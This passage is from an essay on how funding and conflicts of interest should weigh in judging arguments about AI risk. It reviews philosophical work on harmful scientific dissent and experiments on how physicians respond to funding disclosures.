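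Both ratios also count the arguments separately, although many may overlap. If 24 of the 30 rest on the assumption that an advanced AI will pursue fixed goals, one good objection to it would defeat all 24 and leave six arguments on each side. The critics' six would be just as vulnerable if they all depended on engineers always being able to switch off a dangerous system. A single paper that showed the claim to be false would outweigh all 30 arguments for it, however little the paper cost.

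The effort figures are more useful for judging what it means when nobody has refuted an argument. Suppose a flawed argument takes a critic a year of work to refute on average, with the same chance of success at any moment. If critics have ten researcher-years to spread evenly over 30 arguments, they can spend four months on each and would miss 72 per cent of the flaws. The lack of a refutation then multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by only 1.4. With 100 researcher-years, they would miss fewer than 4 per cent, and the lack of a refutation would multiply the odds by 28. When one side has most of the money, its arguments can go unanswered because few people have had time to answer them.

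### When does dissent do harm?

Money can also pay for so many objections that answering them leaves scientists little time for anything else. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) try to identify when such dissent harms knowledge. They start with the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that they say offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted a UN climate report.

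They argue that neither the wish for a particular result nor the political motive is enough to make such an offer harmful to science. Scientists often try to get the result their theory predicts, and a desire for fame or money can usefully spread them across different lines of research. Biddle and Leuschner accept that dissent would probably do harm if its authors cared about nothing but money or politics. But some dissenters are sincere, and outsiders can seldom establish what drives a scientist. They propose instead that dissent from a hypothesis harms knowledge when it meets four conditions together:

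1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks the established standards of its field.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The producers' risks and the public's risks fall largely on different people.

One of their examples is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Manufacturers lose if regulators wrongly decide it is harmful, and the public suffers if they wrongly decide it is safe. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to ill effects, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Bisphenol A is toxic because it resembles oestrogen, and experts in the field had advised using animals that respond to such chemicals. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Another toxicologist could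 spot this fault without knowing the researchers' motives.

Biddle and Leuschner think such dissent slows science by wasting researchers' time and making them afraid to state strong conclusions. In 2005 the congressman Joe Barton cited press coverage of a flawed critique when he demanded funding records, computer code and much else from the climate scientist Michael Mann, who called the demands "a major time sink". Equally poor objections to relativity would do little harm, because no powerful interest would use them to harass physicists.

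De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018), in *The Fight Against Doubt*, argue that the usual tests for bad dissent are flawed. A rule against financial motives would exclude defenders of mainstream science as well as its critics. Furman's review of the book gives two of their examples: Paul Offit, a prominent supporter of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the UN's climate panel who had investments in alternative energy. Bad faith is no easier to use as a test, since scientists have many motives at once.

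They also object to Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS do great harm, but their claims threaten drug companies' profits, so the conditions about producers do not fit. Miller points out that this does not refute Biddle and Leuschner, who said only that their conditions were sufficient, not that all harmful dissent must meet them. A more serious difficulty is that dissenters and their opponents often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. For example, one group may discard as noise a result that the other considers the main finding.

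De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather build trust in science than regulate dissent. As president of South Africa, Thabo Mbeki consulted AIDS dissenters because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism. According to Furman's review, 330,000 people died avoidably as a result. On this view, the dissenters would have done little damage if Mbeki had trusted the mainstream. Nash replies in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* that ignoring bad dissent can also be dangerous, and that acting against it is sometimes the best option. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* puts less weight on agendas and consequences, and argues that the harm comes from skewed research combined with effective publicity.

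Biddle and Leuschner agree with de Melo-Martín and Intemann that motives are a poor practical test. The most useful of the four conditions is the one about standards, because applying it requires the reader to examine the research. It is also the hardest to apply to AI risk, since researchers have no settled method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe and therefore few standards to break. The condition about severe consequences is too easy to meet, because anyone who doubts a predicted extinction meets it, however weak the prediction. So the four conditions give little reason to dismiss sceptics of AI risk, even those who take industry money. They also leave out the harm that exaggerated warnings can do. If such warnings delayed a useful medical system, patients would suffer as well as companies.

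### The sceptics' incentives

A reader who discounts donors' warnings should also discount reassurance from people with a stake in AI. When a company reports that its new model passed a safety test, readers have to trust the company's account of that test and trust it to disclose any tests the model failed. Readers can examine an investor's reasons for claiming that AI systems will never form plans of their own, though they may wonder which objections the investor left out.

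Academics with no industry money have interests too. In *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, Königs (2025) argues that the way the discipline is organised pressures AI ethicists to portray the technology critically. Kumar adds that journals are more likely to accept articles that criticise AI, and that grants tend to go to people who can describe an ethical problem. AI has also made academics' work harder by helping students cheat, and it may reduce the status that comes with expertise. Kumar cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

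Some of these interests favour warnings of catastrophe and others favour doubt. An academic rewarded for criticising AI could gain by warning of extinction, since such a warning is also a criticism. But someone whose career depends on studying biased software may want attention and grants to stay on present harms, and someone who feels threatened by AI may want to believe that its abilities are exaggerated. Neither Kumar nor Königs shows that such motives explain scepticism about catastrophe, and a sceptic's argument still has to be judged on its merits.

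Kumar thinks the companies' money matters less than academics' own interests, because most work in AI ethics is critical and "a few industry-funded enthusiasts hardly skew the literature". Callender answered in the comments on the open letter that a funded minority can have a large effect. Public and non-profit funders paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, but the industry's reports still reached Congress and the press. Kumar replied that he had been answering the charge that industry was flooding the field. Callender's point is sound for public debate, where a few spokesmen can get half the coverage, while Kumar's applies better to what philosophers read in their own journals.

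Accusations about funding settle little when there are interests on every side. *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment* gives the example of opponents of vaccination, who can point to real scandals involving doctors and drug companies. A reader who discounts both sides' reports equally may still lean the same way as before, but should be less confident.

### Does disclosure help readers?

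Kumar supports disclosure but fears that journals might later exclude authors with industry ties. Callender says that he and O'Connor want only transparency, though he thinks refusing money is sometimes justified, as with tobacco and public health. Both assume that readers can use the information, but experiments with doctors give mixed evidence for this.

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, showed 269 American internists summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and the information about funding. The doctors recognised the better trials, but they trusted a trial less if industry had paid for it, whatever its quality. This uniform discount is partly justified, because the quality of one trial doesn't show whether the company left others unpublished. According to NEJM's *Why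 I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the doctors also knew that the study was about funding, so they may have been more suspicious than usual.

In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011), hospital clinicians read a description of a fictional antidepressant study. Those who learned that the lead researcher had several conflicts of interest rated the study about 31 per cent less credible. But *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on French family doctors' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

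In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of abstracts. Abstracts that disclosed industry funding scored 4.64 on average and those that did not scored 4.76, a difference that was not significant. The psychiatrists trusted negative results more than positive ones (5.10 against 4.29). They showed no sign of giving negative results extra trust when industry had paid for the study, although a finding against the sponsor's interests should normally be more credible.

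John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran the most realistic test, described in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, at a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In a trial involving 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, they randomly chose which reviewers would see authors' disclosures. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74, and the others gave 2.70. Even when authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the declaration did not give lower scores (2.96 against 2.85, confidence interval for the difference −0.05 to 0.26). Yet the reviewers believed they could correct for conflicts they knew about.

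UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests the reviewers ignored the disclosures because nobody had told them how to use the information. A reviewer who learns only that a company paid cannot tell how much to discount a result. Some reviewers may also have thought their job was to judge what was on the page.

These experiments measured how much readers trusted the research, not whether their judgements became more accurate. Doctors who distrust every sponsored trial may reject good treatments along with bad ones. A better experiment would use old trials whose findings later research has confirmed or overturned, and test whether readers who are told who funded each trial are better at judging which findings held up.
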